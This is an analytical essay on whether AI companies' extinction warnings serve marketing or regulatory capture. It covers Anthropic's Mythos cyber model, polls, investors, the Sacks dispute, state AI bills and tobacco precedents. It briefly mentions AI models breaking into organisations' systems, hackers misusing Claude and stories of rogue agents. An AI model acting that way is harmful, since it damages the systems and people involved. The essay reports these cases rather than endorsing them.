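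*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was a big advance at finding flaws in the first place. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.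 Epoch still concluded that Mythos's abilities were more than hype.

None of these tests could establish why Anthropic held the model back. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's task was to measure what Mythos could do and "not to judge Anthropic's motives". The tests also could not show that holding it back was necessary. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos, and that others used tests that were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

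An outside test may even make a warning more effective as advertising, because a buyer who would discount a boast from Anthropic has less reason to discount the same result from a government laboratory. According to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, Sam Altman dismissed the Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing". Not long after, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, perhaps because it had decided that the danger was real or that the marketing worked.

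### Experiments on flawed products and forbidden films

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI developer's warning makes people keener to buy its products, invest in it or apply for a job there. The closest research is about advertisements that admit a weakness and about warning labels on entertainment.

An advertisement that admits a weakness is called a two-sided message. It usually praises the product's important qualities and concedes a less important one, as a restaurant might boast about its food and admit that the chairs are uncomfortable. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, found that two-sided advertisements tend to be more credible than purely favourable ones. Some later experiments found that such advertisements also made people more inclined to buy. Olson thinks AI executives benefit from this effect, particularly with educated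 or sceptical listeners.

The effect on credibility could well carry over to AI. The effect on sales is more doubtful, because the possibility that a product could kill its customers is not a minor drawback. Research outside advertising also gives reason for doubt, since it found that two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones when they answer the objection they raise, but worse when they leave it unanswered. Amodei usually answers the objection by arguing that careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do. The 2023 extinction statement offered no answer, so this research gives little reason to think it would have increased sales.

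In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether a warning label on a violent programme would put viewers off or attract them as forbidden fruit. Warning labels attracted viewers more than labels that only described the content, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General.

Later work suggests that the effect is limited. Gosselt et al. (2012) describe an overview that found high age ratings and content warnings made products more attractive to children and adolescents aged 8 to 17, but may have made them less attractive to younger children. A pooled analysis of studies across several media found only a small effect, among males aged 11 to 22, a group that includes few buyers of software for large companies.

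There are other reasons to doubt that the result applies to AI. People can tell themselves that violent television harms only other viewers, but that is hard to believe about human extinction. A forbidden-fruit effect also requires a restriction, and anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT or Claude. The comparison works better for Mythos, which most people could not get. If the Surgeon General result carries over at all, a warning from the UK institute should increase a model's appeal more than a warning from Anthropic would.

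### Consumers and the polls

Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans accept that AI is important but don't like it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites an NBC News survey of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively, a worse result than for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Fast Company reported that 57% of respondents to an NBC poll in March said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. A Quinnipiac poll the same month found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

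These figures count against the view that the warnings are winning over the public, but they don't show that warnings reduce sales. Fast Company notes that opinion has soured while usage has risen. People may use a product at work even if they wish nobody had invented it. The polls also can't separate the effect of talk about extinction from that of worries about jobs, cheating, energy use and bad advice, which would make AI less popular even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction.

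The companies' paid advertising is better evidence of what they think sells, because they pay to reach consumers and control every word. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Fast Company's columnist received a promotional email suggesting that ChatGPT could "draft a kind text asking to reschedule" a meeting. The companies promote small conveniences, apparently because they don't expect danger to sell subscriptions.

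The attention a warning receives is also hard to predict. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached roughly 1 million in two days. The argument had hardly changed, so a marketing department could not have counted on the reaction to Coxon's post.

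The company might not have wanted the publicity either. Coxon later joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Several chief executives had already told Axios privately that they feared a movement to "ban AI" before the 2028 election. A ban or a long pause would cost a developer far more than favorable news coverage could earn it.

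### Business buyers

Axios suggests that a message that frightens consumers could still attract large business customers. Mythos is the best example. If a bank expects criminals to get hold of such a model soon, it has good reason to use one on its own software first, so in cybersecurity a warning about the product can directly create demand for it.

Glasswing's partners reported benefits. According to Epoch, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weak points) in under three weeks. But the company had tried the models, so its enthusiasm is evidence that they worked. It might have been just as enthusiastic if Anthropic had announced Mythos as an excellent bug-finding tool without mentioning danger.

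A reputation for danger may make AI harder to sell for ordinary office work. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), from a content-marketing site, argues that danger appeals to people who want to feel like early adopters but repels procurement officers, who fear losing their jobs for choosing a reckless supplier. It also repeats a report from Newport that some investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. That report is second-hand and names nobody, but the worry is plausible.

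Even if the warnings do put businesses off, Anthropic has still grown. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nobody knows how much it would have earned if its warnings had been milder.

### Investors

Critics answer the polls by saying that the companies are trying to impress investors and can tolerate an anxious public. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI agents generate press coverage and impress investors. Axios adds that if AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can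 build it safely, which is useful for their investors to believe.

Anthropic's fundraising is at least compatible with this claim, since the dangers it warned of did not scare investors away. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In November, after the most widely read warnings in its history, it sold shares above its target range of $70 to $78, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

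It is unclear whether the warnings attracted investors. One analyst told WGCU that no company had ever grown so fast and become so dominant. Others worried about an AI bubble and whether the industry's huge spending would pay off. Hindustan Times reported that some investors doubted whether Anthropic could keep up its revenue growth against cheaper open-source tools. Investors would have these concerns about any expensive, fast-growing software company.

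The price doesn't show whether the warnings helped or hurt Anthropic's valuation. The final valuation was well below the $2 trillion under discussion in early October, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% over roughly the same period, which could explain at least part of the difference.

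A better test would compare a company's share price just before and after a warning, and subtract the movement of the wider market. No such study of AI warnings seems to exist. It would hardly have been possible for OpenAI and Anthropic before 19 November 2026, because neither company had publicly traded shares. OpenAI still has none. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reported that OpenAI had postponed its offering until 2027. Researchers could use the share prices of Microsoft or Alphabet, which own stakes in the developers, but both have enormous other businesses.

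Critics who think the warnings are really aimed at investors also have to explain why the companies warn everybody. Large investors can ask for revenue figures and private demonstrations, which don't alarm voters. Public alarm can reduce the value of their investment, and WPXI listed a possible regulatory crackdown by Congress among the difficulties facing the sale. Critics can reply that press coverage is free and reaches smaller investors too. Their theory is most plausible for a young company with little revenue, whose backers have to bet on what the technology might become. By late 2026 Anthropic had sales it could show investors instead.

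### Recruits

There is very little evidence about how warnings affect recruits. AI researchers can judge a laboratory's technical strength from its models and papers, so they hardly need a warning to know that its work is powerful. A warning is more likely to appeal to their conscience. A scientist who fears AI and accepts Amodei's argument about careful companies has a reason to join one, and Leike went to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

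But if the warnings are meant to recruit worried people, they attract the employees most likely to resign and publicly accuse the company of recklessness. Sharma had worked on Anthropic's safeguards, and Coxon left after only four months.

### The argument from share-sale timing

Even if warnings impress some audiences, critics still have to show that companies issue them for that purpose. Their main evidence is timing. Olson observed in April 2026 that Anthropic was warning about Mythos while preparing to sell shares. Marcus made his remark about marketing in June, when both Anthropic and OpenAI filed paperwork for their share sales.

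These companies warn so often that almost any important date will fall close to a warning. OpenAI held back GPT-2 seven years before it filed to sell shares, and Altman was already saying "We face existential risk" in 2023. Nobody appears to have counted the warnings to see whether they became more frequent or more alarming as the share sales approached, which would be needed to show that the sales mattered. The comparison would also have to allow for changes in the technology, since models from three developers broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

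Critics also disagreed about how a coming sale would affect the companies' warnings. Marcus and Olson thought the companies would talk about danger because a sale was coming. The State of AI predicted in June that they would drop the subject before a sale to reassure customers. Amodei was still warning of danger in September, and he did so again on the day the shares began trading. This counts against The State of AI's prediction and fits what Marcus and Olson expected, but a sincere person would also have kept warning. If critics treat both louder and quieter warnings as marketing, the timing of the warnings cannot support their claim.

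Some critics of the warnings think they are sincere. Prasad says talk of extinction makes AI seem more useful, and suspects it could help regulate competitors out of existence, but he has "no doubt" that the people who say it believe it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves.

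Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the executives' motives were part fundraising and part justifying their existence, with some audience engagement and probably a little ego. That sounds reasonable, although he was guessing. The chief executives who spoke privately to Axios seemed less calculating. They felt lost, and disagreed about how to give the public a more uplifting message when AI had so far helped engineers write code but done little for most people.

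## The claim that warnings invite rules that favour large developers

Many critics think the warnings are aimed at legislators rather than customers or investors. On this account, a company frightens lawmakers into passing safety rules that cost its smaller rivals more than they cost the company. The result would be regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, rather than the public. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular of the cynical explanations and thinks it is clearly false.

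This claim is easier to test than the claim that warnings of danger help sell software, because companies take positions on particular bills, and the bills specify which developers they cover.

### How a safety rule can help the firms it restrains

Many compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Someone has to write the safety plan, run the tests, hire the auditor and answer the regulator's letters. Suppose this work costs $10 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this advantage in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes him saying that a company like Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to comply, and that a smaller one might struggle.

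If the rule exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the start-up pays nothing and a company just over that threshold pays 2%.

Large firms can also gain by helping to write the tests. A regulator new to AI has to learn what a good test looks like from the few companies that already run them, and those companies will probably describe their own. If the regulator bases a rule on those tests, the companies can comply with little extra work, while a competitor that works differently has to change its methods.

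The economist George Stigler turned such observations into a general theory. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One benefit industries seek is control over who may enter the market. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

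The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airlines' routes and fares, while a separate body, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), checks that aircraft are safe. The board closed in the 1980s and the FAA continued, so a government can evidently inspect aircraft without limiting how many companies can run airlines. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes an AI regulator modelled on the FAA, but his critics expect one more like the board.

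Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory in 1983. The name refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The theory holds that a rule is more likely to last when it has both kinds of supporter, since the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. The two groups don't need to coordinate.

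The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. But one person can be both, since Amodei could believe every word of his warnings and still run a company that would benefit from the law he proposes. The theory also can't settle whether AI is dangerous, just as Yandle's story doesn't settle whether drinking on Sundays is harmful.

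### The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known version of the accusation was a response to a speech by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, at a conference in Berkeley. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid" and that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. He mainly proposed more openness, saying that people anxious about jobs, children's safety or badly behaved AI should "force us" to publish data about those things.

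He also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which could be a neutral observation about politics or a description of a plan.

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on 14 October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

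Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had supported a state law only because Congress was slow. He compared the disclosures the law required to labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He wanted to avoid a restrictive reaction like the one he thought had held back nuclear power.

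A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The law in question, California's SB 53, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

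The exemption is the better of these two arguments. Most start-ups buy access to models and few build their own. A company could want thousands of start-ups as customers and still not want any to build their own models.

Both sides had supporters with financial interests. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Reid Hoffman, whose investment firm holds a stake in Anthropic, defended the company. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said that Clark's essay was self-serving, but that the complaint was weak coming from Sacks and Elon Musk. It said they had found a better way to shape regulation to benefit their own investments, by working for the president and publicly bullying competitors.

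Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about the effect of rules, so Anthropic's sincerity would not refute it. In May 2025, he called losing control of a superintelligence and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about" but insisted that Anthropic exaggerated them, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In March 2026, MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported, he accepted that the company's motives might be ideological. He said its proposals were regulatory capture "regardless", because they would benefit large companies and create barriers that new ones could not get past.

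The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Anthropic's communications chief called Baker's second-hand claim "complete and utter nonsense".

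Amodei answered the wider charge in a post. He wrote that whether regulation helps large firms "really depends" on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tried to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". But he conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he blamed this on the technology, because models improve as developers spend more on building them. He also supported a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

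Sacks called that "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He said the self-regulating label disguised a new agency that would test and approve models before release, and that China would pull ahead in the meantime.

A queue for frontier models alone would be an odd thing for Anthropic to want, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to wait while their smaller rivals had time to catch up. Sacks's argument is stronger if the rules eventually apply to small companies too, because a six-month delay would hurt a start-up with one product and a year's cash more than it would hurt Google.

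Kahn conceded that safety rules may favour large companies, but he defended them with the example of restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than family restaurants do, he wrote, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

In October 2026 Sacks made a more precise objection, this time to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and that was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) as a frontier model. Sacks argued that because computing gets cheaper, the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

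Anthropic could have answered with its own earlier proposal. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 applied duties only to developers that passed the same computing threshold and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development (Anthropic, 2026). A bill with both tests would leave most start-ups alone however cheap computing became, but Sacks's complaint would be justified if the bill dropped the second test.

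### Yann LeCun and open models

LeCun made a similar accusation two years before Sacks. In October 2023, while still at Meta, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and said the outcome could be that "a small number of companies will control AI", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

LeCun's main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude, Senator Chris Murphy posted about it in alarm. LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025), and said the aim was to restrict open models. In a post of 22 November 2026, reprinted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he made the criticism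 more personal, saying that since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and he could stay in control.

Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. But rules could have the effect LeCun worries about without an explicit ban. Amodei told a Senate hearing in 2023 that once a company releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands". A developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model or take it back. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply but the publisher of an open model could not, whatever its size, so revenue thresholds would not solve the problem.

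The June framework would let a government agency block or withdraw risky models, so LeCun's objection applies to it. The objection shows that the rule would suit Anthropic's way of doing business better than Meta's former one, but not that Anthropic invented the danger to obtain the rule. If a model is dangerous, being unable to recall it is a real safety problem.

### What the companies asked for, bill by bill

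If developers warn in order to get rules that shut out small competitors, they should support such rules when legislators propose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have a mixed record of doing so.

| Proposal | What the companies did | Would it bind them? | How it treats small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI lobbied to soften it | Yes | No general exemption, but the strictest duties for general-purpose models start at about 10²⁵ operations |
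| California SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill; OpenAI opposed it | Yes | Aimed at models costing over $100 million |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI accepted it after it passed | Yes | The main duties start above $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic supported it | Yes | Applies above $500 million in revenue |
| California SB 813 (backed in 2026) | Both backed it | In its original form, only if they sought certification | Certification was voluntary for everyone |
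| California AB 1405 (backed in 2026) | Both backed it | Mostly indirectly, through rules for auditors | Small audit firms would face the rules too |
| Anthropic's federal framework (2026) | Anthropic wrote it | Yes | Exempts firms below both the revenue and the research-spending lines |

OpenAI's conduct in Europe does not fit the usual accusation well. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* magazine, using documents from the European Commission, reported that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The company had told officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could use it in high-risk ways. Later drafts of the Act dropped wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied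 for similar changes, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

OpenAI's behaviour makes more sense as ordinary resistance to regulation, since a company trying to use European law against start-ups would have had little reason to ask for weaker rules. It also fits a different strategy, in which a company talks about danger in general, looks responsible, and opposes the specific rule that would cost it money.

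SB 1047 would have required safety testing for the most expensive models. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a new state agency from the bill and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It then helped to shape the bill's amendments. After they were made, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be made at federal level, and the governor vetoed it.

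The changes made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic and every other covered company. They are evidence that Anthropic wanted less regulation than the bill's sponsors did, but poor evidence that it wanted to keep competitors out.

SB 53 replaced mandatory testing with disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it", and The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters.

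Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since the law puts some lighter duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. But few small companies can afford that much computing, and he was right that the main burden falls on companies like his own.

Anthropic has raised its preferred revenue threshold and lowered its preferred computing threshold. In July 2025, *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million. The company now proposes $500 million, which exempts more firms. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations an acceptable start that might miss some powerful models, and by June 2026 it wanted 10²⁵. The lower computing threshold matters most to mid-sized and large developers, because the revenue and spending tests protect small ones.

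Exemptions don't address one version of the capture argument. Anthropic already publishes safety procedures, system cards and risk reports. A law requiring them would cost it little, but would cost more for a large rival that had done less of this work, such as xAI. The law would favour Anthropic over its large competitors without harming start-ups.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found a pattern that fits this claim. The most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". Companies may have got the laws they wanted, or legislators may have found it easier to agree on measures that some companies had already shown to be possible.

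Anthropic's requests became stricter in 2026. In its June framework, it asked for mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model. The proposals Amodei published on 30 November went further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal one. A company that had captured its regulator would be expected to ask for the opposite, since protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws would be very valuable to it.

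Safety advocates were more critical of the draft bill that had leaked the month before. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. Sacks was attacking the same draft for covering too many companies.

The timing suggests another motive. Amodei (2026) presented his five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as an early outline for legislation when legislation was becoming more likely. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to propose its own version first, whether or not its warnings created the demand for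 one.

Anthropic may gain most clearly from its proposals on China. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to remote data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. These measures would restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors, several of which publish cheap open-weight models, and would cost Anthropic little directly, though Nvidia would lose sales. Amodei says his reason is national security, and he points out that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. He may be right about the danger, but the proposals give critics a stronger example than SB 53 of rules that burden rivals more than their backer.

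The industry's political spending is also divided. MRC Free Speech America reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports restrictions on AI. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding, opposes strict state laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, and the investment firm of Andreessen, who said that AI executives wanted rules to protect them from competition.

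### Who sets the exam and who marks it

The auditing bills raise a narrower suspicion. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models, alleges that developers want to set the criteria for audits and choose the auditors. A company with that control could make sure it passed its audits, even under a law that bound it and exempted every start-up.

In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in court if a model injured someone. If developers could choose among certifiers, a certifier would have a commercial reason to be lenient. AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors and standards for their conduct. The two companies' support for both bills could therefore reflect a desire for either lenient auditors or honest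 ones.

Anthropic's June framework partly answers Stosz's charge. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one ("evaluator shopping"). How well this worked would depend largely on who ran the system, and developers would still be paying the evaluators.

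OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 gives the outside tester less power. It would require a government evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluator could not block a model and that a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would have little force unless the agency had enough staff to keep up with every release. The institute also questioned the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

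The FAA, Amodei's model for regulation, has had trouble with this. It had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks sincerity is irrelevant. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

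For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences American rules for general-purpose AI and what might go wrong as a result. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. This suggests that people who worry about rules favouring large developers are focusing on the wrong kind of capture.

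Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence on academic research, and nine its control of information. Seven mentioned the status that company experts have among officials, and seven influence over the media.

These are the opinions of a small group, and the interviews took place before most of the laws discussed here. They show which channels informed people noticed, but not how much any channel changed a law. Still, public warnings would work through agenda-setting. A company whose executives talk constantly about extinction could steer lawmakers towards some dangers and away from others without asking for rules that keep out start-ups.

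### Philip Morris and the hazard of smoking

Philip Morris spent decades disputing the evidence against cigarettes. In 1999 it acknowledged on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, and it soon began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate tobacco in June 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups supported the law alongside the country's largest cigarette company, another example of the alliance Yandle described between bootleggers and Baptists.

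Other tobacco companies were furious, and opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The name was partly fair, because Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, and advertising restrictions make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from a famous one. Products already on the market in February 2007 could also generally stay there without the review the law required for newer ones. Within months of the law's passage, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to overturn the advertising restrictions. Philip Morris did not join them.

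Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied the company's internal documents, concluded in 2005 that it also hoped regulation would repair its public image, make it seem socially responsible and improve its position in lawsuits.

The strategy reading was largely correct about Philip Morris, but cigarettes were still killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Anyone who inferred from the company's motives that smoking was safe would have been wrong. This precedent doesn't show that AI is also dangerous. Decades of independent research had established the harm from smoking before Philip Morris admitted it, so people didn't have to rely on the company's word. No comparable body of evidence exists for the worst predictions about AI.

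Proof that a developer wanted a favourable law would therefore weaken its warning without showing that AI is safe. It would be much better evidence about the rule, and would give legislators reason to check the size thresholds, the treatment of open models, any protection from lawsuits, and the choice of auditors, where a self-interested drafter would be likely to put an advantage. Legislators can change any of these provisions and keep the rest. Even an unfair rule may reduce harm, as restrictions on cigarette advertising can do while protecting Marlboro's market share. The backer's motive doesn't show that the hazard is imaginary or that the rule could do nothing about it, either of which would justify rejecting the whole bill.

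## The claim that distant dangers draw attention from present harms

Critics also compare AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies are doing something new by talking about possible catastrophes so that politicians pay less attention to the harm AI already does.

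Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the same organisation, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but think extinction is a convenient danger for a company to discuss. They argue that the company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and that profits no longer matter if everyone dies.

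Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has made this argument since 2023. That June, Malay Mail (2023) reported her view that doomsday predictions overshadow harms that researchers had documented for years, such as racial bias in facial recognition. Unlike an extinction that hasn't happened, such harms can give people grounds to sue and regulators reason to order a company to fix its software. In the Fast Company interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she also said that alarm about superintelligence distracts people from the few corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves.

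People who argue this way often combine three claims: that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, that it makes lawmakers neglect those harms, and that companies intend these effects. Any of these could be true without the others. Lawmakers might neglect the harms of facial recognition while voters still worry about them, and a company might try to distract people and fail.

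### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the claim holds for the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

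Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

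The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
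| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

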